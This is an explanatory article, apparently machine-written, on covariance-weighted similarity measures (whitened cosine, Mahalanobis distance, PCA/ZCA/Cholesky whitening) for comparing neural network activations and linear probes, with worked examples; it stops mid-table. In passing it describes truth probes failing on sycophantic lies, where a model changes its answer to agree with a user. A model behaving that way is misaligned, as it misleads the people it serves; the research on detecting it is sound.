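# Whitened and Mahalanobis-based similarity measures for comparing neural representations

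## Activations, probes and covariance: the background

Whitened and Mahalanobis-based similarity measures compare vectors inside a neural network. The usual measure, cosine similarity, depends only on the angle between two vectors and gives every direction equal weight. Whitened and Mahalanobis-based measures instead weight each direction according to how much the network's data vary along it. They do this using the data's covariance, a table of how much each coordinate varies and which coordinates vary together.

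Researchers compare such vectors to learn whether two detectors pick up the same thing, whether two concepts are related inside a model, or whether two networks (or two versions of one network) represent the same data in the same way.

### From inputs to a cloud of points

A neural network passes an input through a series of layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers from the previous one. The list a layer computes for one input is an *activation*. A language model computes one activation per token (a word or a fragment of a word) at every layer. An activation with d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space, or a vector from the origin to that point. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, researchers mostly read activations from the *residual stream*, the vector to which each layer adds its output.

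A prompt of fifty tokens yields fifty activations per layer, which researchers usually reduce to one. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) averages over the last eight tokens of the prompt, while *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) averages over the tokens of the model's response. This choice can greatly change the result. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) compares directions that separate harmful from benign prompts at the same layer. The direction read from the last token was nearly perpendicular to the direction read from the maximum over all tokens.

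A set of inputs gives a cloud of points, one per input. Tsatsos ran 450 prompts from XSTest, a test set with violent-sounding words in both safe and unsafe prompts, such as a safe prompt about how to kill a Python process and its unsafe counterpart about how to kill a human being. Each activation in the study's four base models has between 3,584 and 5,120 numbers, so each prompt became a point in a space with that many dimensions. The safe prompts formed one cloud and the unsafe prompts another.

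Activations can vary mostly along a small number of directions. Each activation in Meta's language model Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 numbers, but Ying and colleagues estimate that the effective dimensionality of their data, roughly the number of directions with appreciable variation, is fewer than 100.

### What researchers compare

The simplest comparison is between two vectors in activation space. Each may be an activation or a *concept vector*, a displacement that represents a concept. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) gives the classic example from word embeddings, where "king" minus "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman", so one displacement seems to represent the change of gender. In language models, researchers commonly compute a concept vector by subtracting the mean activation of one class of inputs from the mean of another. They call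 it a *steering vector* when they add it to activations to change what the model does. It is uncertain how far single displacements represent concepts in this way. Lee and colleagues note that GloVe word embeddings scored 75% on one set of analogy questions but under 30% on a larger one, and that days of the week lie on a circle in some models.

A *probe* is a linear classifier on activations. It consists of a weight vector w, and it gives the activation x a score through the dot product

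w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d,

often with a constant added. A score above some threshold counts as a detection. Moving x in a direction perpendicular to w leaves the score as it was. Probes are cheap, because the model has already computed the activations, and they have left the laboratory: Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, report that their findings informed the probes against misuse that Google runs in user-facing versions of its Gemini model.

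A probe and a concept vector are both stored as d numbers, but *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) argues that they are different kinds of object. A concept vector is a displacement from one point in the space to another, while a probe is a function that maps points to scores. In practice, the same vector is often used as both. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026), a study of diffusion language models, subtracts the mean activation of failed attempts at a problem from the mean of successful ones, then uses the resulting displacement as a probe by projecting new attempts onto it to score them. This is legitimate, but converting between a displacement and a probe requires an assumption about geometry.

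Researchers also compare the full cloud of activations from one network or layer with the full cloud from another. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) describe the standard set-up in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*. Both networks receive the same N inputs, and each produces a matrix with one row per input and one column per neuron. A similarity measure takes the two matrices and returns a number. The networks may have different numbers of neurons, and even when the numbers match, there is no particular reason for the seventeenth neuron in one to correspond to the seventeenth in the other.

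### The shape of a cloud

Take an imaginary layer with two neurons and four inputs, whose activations are (5, 4), (−1, −2), (3, 0) and (1, 2).

The length of a vector is the square root of its dot product with itself, so (3, 0) has length 3 and (1, 2) has length √5. *Cosine similarity* divides the dot product of two vectors by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. For (3, 0) and (1, 2) it is 3/(3√5), about 0.45.

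The mean of the cloud is (2, 1). Subtracting it from each point gives the centred cloud: (3, 3), (−3, −3), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The *variance* of a coordinate is the average of its squared centred values, which is (9 + 9 + 1 + 1)/4 = 5 for the first coordinate and also 5 for the second. The *covariance* of two coordinates is the average product of their centred values, here (9 + 9 − 1 − 1)/4 = 4. It is positive because the coordinates tend to be high together and low together. The *covariance matrix* Σ has the variances on its diagonal and the covariances off it, so its rows here are (5, 4) and (4, 5).

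Σ also gives the variance in every other direction. If w is a probe, the variance of its scores over the cloud is wᵀΣw, where wᵀ is w written as a row. This is because a centred score is w·(x − μ), where μ is the mean. Its square is wᵀ(x − μ)(x − μ)ᵀw, and averaging (x − μ)(x − μ)ᵀ over the cloud gives Σ. For example, the scores of the probe (1, −1) have variance 5 + 5 − 8 = 2.

An *eigenvector* of a matrix is a vector that the matrix stretches without turning, and its *eigenvalue* is the stretching factor. Multiplying (1, 1) by Σ gives (9, 9), so (1, 1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 9. Multiplying (1, −1) by Σ gives back (1, −1), so its eigenvalue is 1. The eigenvectors of a covariance matrix are the axes of the cloud, which are always at right angles to each other, and the eigenvalues are the variances along them. This cloud therefore has a long axis along (1, 1) with variance 9 and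 a short axis along (1, −1) with variance 1. A real layer has thousands of axes with very unequal variances, which is one source of what the literature calls anisotropy.

Researchers normally want the covariance over all the inputs a network might receive, but they have to estimate it from a sample. In *Covariance, Whitening, and the SVD*, Feucht (2026) drew random two-dimensional points from a distribution with variances 0.9 and 3.5 and covariance −0.8. The sample had variances 0.95 and 3.43 and covariance −0.88, which are close to the true values in this two-dimensional case.

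### How well a probe separates two classes

How well a probe separates two classes depends on the covariance of the activations. Suppose that safe prompts form a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud with the covariance matrix Σ above, and that unsafe prompts form an identical cloud displaced by (2, −2). The *signal-to-noise ratio* s of a probe is the distance between the two class means along the probe, divided by the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of the scores within a class. For the probe (1, −1), the mean scores are 4 apart and the standard deviation is √2, so s is about 2.83. For the probe (1, 0), the mean scores are 2 apart and the standard deviation is √5, so s is about 0.89.

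Papers on probes more often report the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. In plain words it is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example, here an unsafe prompt, scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. When the scores in each class are Gaussian, the AUROC follows from s alone. The difference between one unsafe and one safe score is then Gaussian too, with a mean of s standard deviations and a spread of √2 standard deviations, and the AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive:

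AUROC = Φ(s/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. The probe (1, −1) reaches 0.98 and the probe (1, 0) reaches 0.74.

Ying and colleagues trained probes to tell true statements from false ones. The probes scored above 0.95 on new examples of the kind they were trained on, but about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where a model changes its answer to agree with the user. One probe was trained on a dataset in which the prompt asks for dishonesty, so a true statement counts as the lie. That probe scored about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements, well below chance, meaning it mostly ranked them in the wrong order.

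A detector with a high AUROC can still be unusable, because AUROC measures how well it ranks examples, regardless of the threshold chosen. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* reports a deployed classifier with an AUROC of 0.94 that caught only 30% of harmful prompts when its threshold was set to flag 1% of benign ones.

The two toy probes lie 45° apart, so their cosine similarity is 0.71, but the second has only 32% of the first one's signal-to-noise ratio because turning the probe toward the long axis of the clouds adds a lot of noise. If the clouds were round, with the same variance in every direction, turning a probe away from the best direction by an angle θ would multiply the gap between the means by cos θ and leave the standard deviation unchanged, so the second probe would keep 71% of the first one's signal-to-noise ratio.

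The round-cloud calculation can also underestimate how much separation a probe keeps. Tsatsos trained probes for harmful requests on base models and applied them unchanged to distilled versions, which developers make by fine-tuning a base model on text from a stronger one. Distillation had turned the direction from the mean safe prompt to the mean unsafe prompt by 30° to 35°. The calculation predicted that the old probes would keep 82% to 86% of the available separation, but they kept 88% to 98%. This would be expected if part of the turn was in directions to which the probe does not respond. Tsatsos calls the pattern exploratory, since it was found in four models and did not recur consistently in their chat versions.

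### Angles depend on an inner product

The length of a vector and the angle between two vectors depend on the choice of *inner product*, and the dot product is one of many. An inner product is a rule that assigns a number to every pair of vectors, is symmetric and linear in each of them, and gives a positive number for any non-zero vector paired with itself. Every inner product on lists of d numbers has the form uᵀMv, where M is a symmetric matrix that is *positive definite*, meaning that uᵀMu is positive for every non-zero u. The dot product is the case where M is the identity matrix.

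The ordinary cosine depends on the units used for each neuron, which is a reason to consider alternatives. Suppose we measure the first neuron of the toy layer in units half as large, so that all its values double. The perpendicular vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) become (2, 1) and (2, −1), whose cosine is 0.6. Yet no information has changed, and a probe gives the same scores if we halve its first weight. Rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling preserve the angles between vectors, as Klabunde and colleagues explain, but invertible linear changes of coordinates generally do not.

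Some of these changes make no difference to the network's behaviour either. A language model scores each possible next token by the dot product of its final activation with a vector for that token. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that applying any invertible matrix to the token vectors and the compensating matrix to the activations leaves every output probability unchanged.

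Yao and colleagues accept that the ordinary angles in a trained network are a fact about that network, but they argue that anyone making a more general claim must first show that the angles are stable across training runs. The freedom to change coordinates without affecting the output also varies within the network. Inside standard dot-product attention, the mechanism by which tokens exchange information, one can rewrite the query and key vectors with any invertible matrix and get the same output, but this leaves the residual stream unchanged. For most probes, then, the shape of the data is a better reason to abandon the ordinary dot product.

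Once M is open, so is the cosine. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, write the general weighted form as

cos_M(u, v) = uᵀMv / (√(uᵀMu) · √(vᵀMv)).

The generalised cosine defined by a matrix M always lies between −1 and 1, and it equals the ordinary cosine when M is the identity matrix. Covariance-based measures for pairs of vectors use the covariance matrix Σ or its inverse Σ⁻¹ as M. Using Σ⁻¹ corresponds to whitening, a change of coordinates that gives the centred activations the same variance in every direction.

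The choice between M = Σ and M = Σ⁻¹ can change the sign of the similarity. In the toy cloud, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have an ordinary cosine of 0, but their cosine is 0.8 with M = Σ and −0.8 with M = Σ⁻¹.

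## How cosine similarity can mislead

Cosine similarity between two activations can mislead when the mean activation is far from the origin, when a few directions hold most of the variance, or when the coordinates are arbitrary. Papers often treat the first two as a single problem called *anisotropy*, but subtracting the mean fixes only the first.

### A shared offset

Suppose every activation in a layer has a first coordinate of about 10, and take x = (10, 1, 0) and z = (10, −1, 0). Their dot product is 99 and each has length √101, so their cosine is 99/101, or about 0.98. If the mean activation is (10, 0, 0), subtracting it leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 0), whose cosine is −1. The high cosine came entirely from the shared offset, which contains no information about how x and z differ. Centring the data removes this offset without requiring a covariance matrix.

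*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured the average cosine between randomly chosen words in the early language models ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. Vectors spread evenly over all directions would give an average of 0. GPT-2's average was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and close to 1 in the last layer, where almost any two words looked alike. Ethayarajh concluded that the activations occupy a narrow cone, and subtracted the random-pair average from the study's other similarities to correct for this. The correction shows whether a cosine of 0.95 is high for a given layer. Unlike centring, which subtracts the mean vector from each activation before the cosine is computed, it cannot change which pairs rank as most similar, because it subtracts the same amount from every pair.

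Later work adopted the mean cosine of random pairs as a measure of anisotropy, although it mainly detects an offset from the origin. A round cloud far from the origin has a mean cosine near 1. A centred cloud spread evenly along a single line is as uneven as a cloud can be, but its mean cosine is 0 because half of its pairs point the same way and half point in opposite ways. Measures built on the covariance matrix detect the unevenness directly. These include the share of the total variance that lies along the longest axis and the participation ratio, which is the square of the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares. The participation ratio estimates how many directions the cloud varies in. For the four-point cloud of the previous section, with eigenvalues 9 and 1, it is 100/82, or about 1.2 directions out of two.

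### Averages over texts of different lengths

When researchers average activations over a text's tokens, an offset also makes cosines depend on how long the texts are. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, work out the size of the effect. They model each token's activation as a shared offset μ plus random noise with variance σ² in each of d directions. Averaging over n tokens keeps μ intact and shrinks the noise by a factor of √n. For two unrelated texts of m and n tokens, the expected cosine is approximately

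1 / √((1 + ρ/m)(1 + ρ/n)), where ρ = σ²d/‖μ‖².

As the texts grow longer, both averages approach μ and the cosine approaches 1, whatever the texts are about. Mitra and Kumar checked this on random vectors with 4,096 coordinates, an offset of length 10 and σ = 1, which makes ρ about 41. The formula gives a cosine of 0.71 for two texts of 100 tokens, and 0.79 if one of them has 333 tokens instead.

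They then ran Python, Java, JavaScript and Go solutions to 164 programming problems through four code models. The ratio of the shorter token count to the longer one explained 60% to 79% of the variance in cosine similarity. In the general language model Mistral-7B, the ratio explained 23% for English–French sentence pairs and 33% for English–German ones.

The formula accounts for a length effect, but it does not support two claims that Mitra and Kumar base on it. They expect the effect to grow with anisotropy. For two texts of equal length n, however, the cosine changes with length at a rate of ρ/(n + ρ)², which is greatest when ρ equals n and fades for very large and very small offsets. Since a larger offset makes ρ smaller, the effect grows with the offset only until ρ falls to n. They also attribute Python's apparent closeness to other programming languages to its short token sequences,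 but by the formula, short texts should have lower cosines, which would make Python look less similar to those languages.

Mitra and Kumar do not test whitening, so their results don't show whether weighting by the covariance would remove the artefact. They recommend centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares whole matrices of activations without averaging them. Under CKA, the length ratio explained at most 5% of the variance in the code models, but they computed CKA only on tokens that both texts contain, which is another difference from the cosine test.

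In their model, the noise has the same variance in every direction, so weighting by Σ⁻¹ multiplies every inner product by the same constant and leaves the cosine unchanged. Subtracting μ brings the expected cosine of unrelated texts to 0 at every length. Whitening would therefore remove the artefact only because it normally begins with centring. A smaller length effect would probably remain in related texts. Two solutions to the same problem, for example, share content beyond μ, and averaging over more tokens reduces the noise relative to that content. It is therefore still worth comparing texts of similar length, as Mitra and Kumar advise.

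### A few dominant directions

Now suppose the first coordinate is 10 for half of the inputs and −10 for the other half. The mean is zero, so centring changes nothing, and the cosine of (10, 1, 0) and (10, −1, 0) stays at 0.98. Cosine similarity separates the inputs into two groups by their first coordinate, and the other coordinates barely affect it.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found something close to this in real models. The cosine of u and v is a sum over coordinates,

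cos(u, v) = Σᵢ uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖‖v‖),

so each term is the contribution of one coordinate. Timkey and van Schijndel averaged these contributions over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia in BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet. Each model has 768 coordinates per layer, so equal contributions would be 0.13% each. In layers 10 and 11 of XLNet, a single coordinate contributed at least 99% of the average cosine. In the last layer of GPT-2, three coordinates contributed 97%. In the older word embeddings Word2Vec and GloVe, which give each word one fixed vector, no coordinate contributed much more than a tenth.

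A constant offset in one coordinate could by itself produce such high average cosines. In XLNet's last layer, the dominant coordinate has a mean of 180, while the others average about −0.08. Timkey and van Schijndel therefore also tested which coordinates determine whether one pair looks more similar than another. They removed the top coordinates, recomputed the cosines and measured how much of the variation in the original cosines the new ones explained. After they removed one coordinate, the new cosines explained 3% of the variation in XLNet's last layer and 5% in layer 11 of BERT. In GPT-2's last layer, the new cosines explained 82% after they removed one coordinate and 23% after they removed three. A handful of coordinates thus determined which tokens counted as similar, as well as how high the average cosine was.

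These coordinates often had little effect on the model's output. When Timkey and van Schijndel set them to zero in the last layer of GPT-2 or XLNet, the predicted distribution over words hardly changed. The coordinates' values tended to depend on whether a token was a full stop or came first in the input.

Timkey and van Schijndel tested whether the distortion hid useful information by comparing the models' cosines with human similarity ratings for 4,577 word pairs. They then *standardized* the activations by subtracting the mean from each coordinate and dividing by its standard deviation. This brought the cosines closer to the human ratings in every model, except in the early layers of BERT. Subtracting the mean alone also helped in most cases, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where a few coordinates have exceptionally high variance, which centring does not reduce.

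After standardization, the last layers also matched human ratings about as well as the middle layers did. This reversed a conclusion from earlier studies, which had found that the last layers agree poorly with human judgments and had inferred that these layers specialize in the training task and lose general information about meaning.

Standardizing uses only the diagonal of the covariance matrix Σ, so it fails when the dominant direction runs across several coordinates. In the four-point cloud from the previous section, both coordinates have variance 5. Dividing each by √5 shrinks the cloud evenly, so the variance along (1, 1) remains nine times the variance along (1, −1). Removing that imbalance also requires the off-diagonal entries of Σ, which whitening uses.

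### Outliers in current language models

Extreme coordinates also occur in newer models than the ones Timkey and van Schijndel tested. Recent papers call the most extreme values *massive activations*. According to *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026), a hidden representation typically contains fewer than ten of them, and they act as fixed biases in the network. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) reports that they are hundreds or thousands of times the typical magnitude, concentrated at a single token position, and nearly constant across inputs. It also cites evidence that removing them can degrade a model, unlike removing the coordinates that Timkey and van Schijndel set to zero in GPT-2 and XLNet.

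A massive activation sits at one position, so its effect on a cosine depends on which tokens the researcher reads. An average over the whole prompt may include it, while an activation from the last token may not. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes massive activations from the older kind of outlier, which belongs to a whole coordinate. The older kind can affect every token.

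*Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports activation values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 30 to 40 in the final layers of Llama-3-8B and OLMo-1124-7B, where activations grow gradually. In models with very large values in their middle layers, one or two principal components (the longest axes of the cloud of activations) explained 50% to 90% of the variance in those layers, while models with gradual growth needed hundreds. Raw cosine similarity may therefore work acceptably in Llama-3-8B but be nearly useless in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B.

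*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) tests how much this matters in practice. It compares cosine with 18 other similarity measures on seven datasets, using 19 models that turn sentences into vectors, including Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each measure's score is its Spearman rank correlation with human labels. In ten models, no single coordinate held more than 1% of the total variance, and the best alternative beat cosine by an average of only 0.001. In the other nine, the best alternative beat cosine by 0.055. The best alternatives for those nine included a measure that compares only the rank order of coordinates, so a very large coordinate counts only as the largest.

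The share of variance in the largest coordinate correlated with the advantage over cosine at 0.95, compared with 0.69 for the mean cosine of random pairs. The gap between the two correlations narrows when rank correlations are used, and much of it comes from GPT-2, where one coordinate holds 41% of the variance. Still, the result fits the distinction between an offset and an uneven cloud, since the mean cosine can be high for reasons unrelated to how the variance is spread.

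Parupudi then removed the ten longest axes from each model's vectors. In the nine uneven models, cosine's average score rose from 0.324 to 0.417, and the advantage of the alternatives fell by 87%. Removing ten random directions reduced that advantage by only 10%, so the longest axes were probably the cause. In the ten evenly spread models, removing the longest axes lowered cosine's score by 0.014, because those axes carried real information. A measure that suppresses all high-variance directions can therefore lose useful information.

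### Whether anisotropy is inherent to transformers

*Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) argues that anisotropy arises from the attention mechanism, because training leads the model to attend sharply to a few tokens. An earlier theory attributed anisotropy to some tokens being far rarer than others. But high average cosines also appear in models that process individual characters and in transformers trained on images or audio, so the statistics of word tokens cannot be the whole explanation.

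Token frequency still seems to contribute to anisotropy. In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) followed token embeddings through training and measured how far each one moved from its own average position. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, frequent tokens moved less, with a correlation of about −0.5 between log-frequency and distance. In two EuroBERT models, the correlations were −0.2 and 0.1. Bernas and colleagues suggest that EuroBERT's different training task and more balanced mix of languages weaken the effect. They also review arguments that anisotropy can be useful, for instance because a perfectly even spread is hard to reconcile with activations that form clusters.

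The evidence on outlier coordinates is mixed. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces massive activations to the normalization and feed-forward weights of a single layer. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) tried to make them unnecessary by giving small models of 160 and 290 million parameters a separate, protected channel for their answer. The outlier formed again inside the new channel, which suggests that it serves some function.

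Two cases count against the claim that transformers must develop dominant coordinates. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* describes a 1.4-billion-parameter model that Park and colleagues trained on a trillion tokens without the usual outliers. They replaced the standard optimizer, Adam, which scales each parameter's updates separately and can give individual coordinates a special status. In Parupudi's data, multilingual BERT, a plain language model, spreads its variance evenly. These cases do not refute the 2024 paper's claim about high average cosines, because a model can have an offset without a dominant coordinate.

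### Arbitrary coordinates

The third problem would remain even if the cloud were round and centred. As the previous section noted, some changes of coordinates leave a language model's output unchanged. The reason is that the probability of each next token y depends only on the dot products of the final activation λ with the token vectors γ_y, called *unembedding vectors*:

P(y) = exp(λ·γ_y) / Σ_y′ exp(λ·γ_y′).

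Take any invertible matrix A, replace every unembedding vector γ by Aγ, and replace every final activation λ by A⁻ᵀλ, where A⁻ᵀ is the transposed inverse of A. Each dot product becomes

(A⁻ᵀλ)ᵀ(Aγ) = λᵀA⁻¹Aγ = λᵀγ,

so every probability stays the same. The cosines do not. In the earlier example, doubling the first coordinate raised the cosine of (1, 1) and (1, −1) from 0 to 0.6. If A does this to two unembedding vectors, two final activations with the same starting values become (1/2, 1) and (1/2, −1), whose cosine is −0.6. One change of coordinates has made the tokens look similar and the activations look opposed, and nobody who saw only the model's predictions could detect it.

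In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) multiplied the hidden activations of a small trained network for recognising handwritten digits by an invertible matrix, then adjusted the final classifier to compensate. Every prediction stayed the same, but the cosine between two activations changed by 0.13 on average. Cain also compared each input's ten nearest neighbours before and after the change. The average overlap, measured as the number of inputs on both lists divided by the number on either, was 0.72. Cain describes this as 28% of neighbours changing, but two lists of ten with that overlap share about 8.4 members, so roughly 16% of each list was new.

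An image classifier gave a similar overlap. When the matrix stretched some directions twenty times as much as others, 37% of the classifier's inputs had a different nearest neighbour. Cain proposes whitening as one way to choose standard coordinates. The experiments confirm that networks can make the same predictions but have different cosine similarities. Because Cain inserted the matrices by hand, the experiments do not show that ordinary training leaves networks in arbitrarily stretched coordinates.

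In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) found a case in which the training objective does not determine how much each coordinate is stretched. They studied linear recommender models, which learn a vector for each user and each item so that their dot product predicts whether the user will choose the item. Training also penalises large values to prevent overfitting. If this penalty applies to the product of the two learned matrices, stretching a coordinate of the item vectors and shrinking the matching coordinate of the user vectors by the same factor leaves the objective unchanged. In one version of the model, one such rescaling gives every pair of different items a cosine of exactly 0, so by this measure each item is similar only to itself.

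If the penalty applies to each matrix separately, the solution is unique up to rotation, and its cosines are unique because rotation doesn't change them. Steck and colleagues compare this penalty to weight decay, a standard technique for training deep networks, so their result does not straightforwardly imply that a language model's cosines are arbitrary. They expect similar or larger problems in deep models, but they derive the result only for linear ones. They also leave open whether the unique cosines measure similarity well.

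*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) replies that the training objective causes the problem, not cosine. If training forces every item vector to have length 1, stretching the coordinates would generally break that constraint, so the objective no longer permits arbitrary stretching. Rescaling the vectors to length 1 after training does not help, because they already contain the arbitrary stretch. This defence covers embedding models trained to be compared by cosine, but not the internal activations of an ordinary language model. Such training also does not guarantee a good result. Parupudi's study includes E5-Mistral, which was trained with a cosine objective, but the model's variance is still concentrated in a few directions, and other measures beat cosine on it.

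### What architecture and training fix

Before the final step, the architecture of a language model rules out many of the coordinate changes that would otherwise leave its output unchanged. Most current models normalize the residual stream before each block reads it, usually with RMSNorm, which divides an activation by the root mean square of its coordinates. This quantity is proportional to the activation's Euclidean length. Rotating the whole residual stream preserves that length, and the weights that follow can undo the rotation. Stretching some directions more than others changes the length by a different factor for each activation, and no fixed set of weights can undo that. The coordinates can therefore change only in ways that preserve cosines. After the last normalization, one can apply any invertible matrix to the activations and compensate by changing the unembedding vectors.

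Even there, training may favour some coordinates. The choice of A doesn't change the probabilities, but it does change the steps of gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) analyse a simplified model of language in which each token expresses a set of yes-or-no concepts and each context settles some of them. Each concept has one displacement between activations, from contexts that leave it open or deny it to contexts that assert it, and another between unembedding vectors. Training has to make the dot product of these two displacements large, and gradient descent does this by moving each towards the other, so they end up pointing the same way. Jiang and colleagues prove this for a simplified part of the training problem, and in their simulations the average cosine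 between the two displacements was between 0.97 and 0.99.

This alignment gives Euclidean angles a meaning that the probabilities alone do not. If two concepts are unrelated, learning about one should not change the odds of the other, so the activation displacement for one must have a dot product of 0 with the unembedding displacement for the other, whatever the coordinates. If each concept's activation and unembedding displacements also point the same way, the unembedding displacements of the two concepts must be perpendicular. Jiang and colleagues found that displacements for different concepts in Meta's LLaMA-2 are nearly perpendicular.

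The LLaMA-2 result is weaker evidence than it looks, because random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular. Jiang and colleagues also warn that the conditions of their theorem can fail in real models, where the two kinds of displacement may match only partly. In their simulations, the displacements were nearly perpendicular even for concepts that depended on each other, so a cosine near 0 does not show that two concepts are unrelated.

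## Mahalanobis distance and whitening

Whitening transforms a set of activations so that they have the same variance in every direction. *Mahalanobis distance* is the Euclidean distance between two whitened points, and *whitened cosine* is the cosine similarity between them. On centred data, a few high-variance directions don't dominate either measure, and neither depends on the coordinates in which a network stores its activations.

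### Distance in units of spread

A difference between two numbers is large or small only relative to how much such numbers vary. If a probe's scores have a standard deviation of 10, two prompts whose scores differ by 5 are close together. If the standard deviation is 1, they are far apart. In 1936 P. C. Mahalanobis extended this idea to many measurements at once, prompted by the problem of comparing skulls. For two activations x and y, his distance is

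d(x, y) = √((x − y)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − y)),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the data. An axis of the cloud with variance λ is an eigenvector of Σ⁻¹ with eigenvalue 1/λ. The formula therefore takes the difference between x and y along each axis, squares it, divides it by the variance along that axis, and adds up the results before taking the root.

The four-point cloud from the first section has variance 9 along (1, 1) and variance 1 along (1, −1). Its centred points are (3, 3), (−3, −3), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The Euclidean distance from the mean is 4.24 for (3, 3) and 1.41 for (1, −1). The squared Mahalanobis distance is 18/9 = 2 for (3, 3) and 2/1 = 2 for (1, −1), so all four points are at the same Mahalanobis distance from the mean. This is because (3, 3) is three times as far out as (1, −1), but the cloud's standard deviation is also three times as large in that direction.

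To see why this is Euclidean distance after whitening, let W be a matrix that whitens the data. The covariance matrix of the transformed activations Wx is WΣWᵀ, and whitening requires it to be the identity matrix I. Since WΣWᵀ = I, the matrix W is invertible and Σ = W⁻¹(Wᵀ)⁻¹. Inverting both sides gives the condition that Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer (2015), in *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation*, use to define a whitening matrix:

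WᵀW = Σ⁻¹.

The squared Euclidean distance between two whitened activations is then

‖Wx − Wy‖² = (x − y)ᵀWᵀW(x − y) = (x − y)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − y),

which is the squared Mahalanobis distance between the original ones. The same substitution turns the ordinary cosine of two whitened vectors u and v into the whitened cosine:

cos(Wu, Wv) = uᵀΣ⁻¹v / (√(uᵀΣ⁻¹u) · √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)).

If u and v are activations, one has to subtract the mean first. A concept vector needs no centring because it is a difference, so any shared offset has already cancelled. (A probe's weight vector needs weighting by Σ instead of Σ⁻¹.) Kessy and colleagues point out that Wx has identity covariance whether or not the data are centred. Code can therefore whiten activations correctly but leave in an offset that raises every cosine. Mahalanobis distance is unaffected because the offset cancels in x − y.

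### Two worked examples

Suppose Σ = diag(100, 1), so the two coordinates have variances 100 and 1 and no covariance. The centred vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, as in the previous section. Whitening divides the first coordinate by its standard deviation of 10 and leaves the second unchanged, which gives (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose cosine is 0. The values 10 in the first coordinate and ±1 in the second are each one standard deviation from the mean, so whitening gives them equal weight, and the agreement in the first coordinate cancels the disagreement in the second.

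Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation was enough in that case because the coordinates were uncorrelated. If both coordinates instead have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, the axes of the cloud run along (1, 1), with variance 1.8, and (1, −1), with variance 0.2. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have the same Euclidean length, √2, but their Mahalanobis lengths are √(2/1.8), about 1.05, and √(2/0.2), about 3.16. The second is larger because the coordinates usually rise together, so a point with one coordinate a standard deviation above the mean and the other a standard deviation below is much rarer than a point with both a standard deviation above. Standardizing each coordinate would leave the two lengths equal, because both standard deviations are already 1.

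Mahalanobis distance also removes the dependence on arbitrary coordinates. If an invertible matrix A replaces every activation x by Ax, the covariance matrix becomes AΣAᵀ and its inverse becomes (Aᵀ)⁻¹Σ⁻¹A⁻¹. The squared distance in the new coordinates is

(x − y)ᵀAᵀ(Aᵀ)⁻¹Σ⁻¹A⁻¹A(x − y) = (x − y)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − y),

so A cancels. It cancels from the whitened cosine in the same way. The matrices that Cain inserted into a digit classifier would therefore have left whitened cosines unchanged, provided that one recomputed the covariance in the new coordinates. The price is a dependence on the dataset that supplies Σ. Two researchers who study the same pair of activations but estimate Σ from different prompts can get different answers.

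### PCA, ZCA and Cholesky whitening

The condition WᵀW = Σ⁻¹ has infinitely many solutions. We can write Σ = UΛUᵀ, where the columns of U are unit vectors along the axes of the cloud and Λ is a diagonal matrix of the variances along those axes. Three choices of W are common.

*PCA whitening* (principal component analysis) uses W = Λ^(−1/2)Uᵀ. It rotates the cloud until its axes line up with the coordinate axes, then divides each new coordinate by its standard deviation. *ZCA whitening* (zero-phase component analysis) uses W = UΛ^(−1/2)Uᵀ, which is the symmetric matrix Σ^(−1/2). It applies PCA whitening, then rotates the cloud back. *Cholesky whitening* factors Σ⁻¹ into LLᵀ, where L is lower triangular, and uses W = Lᵀ.

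In the four-point cloud, with Σ having rows (5, 4) and (4, 5), the three methods send the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) to different places:

| Method | (1, 0) becomes | (0, 1) becomes |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | (0.24, 0.71) | (0.24, −0.71) |
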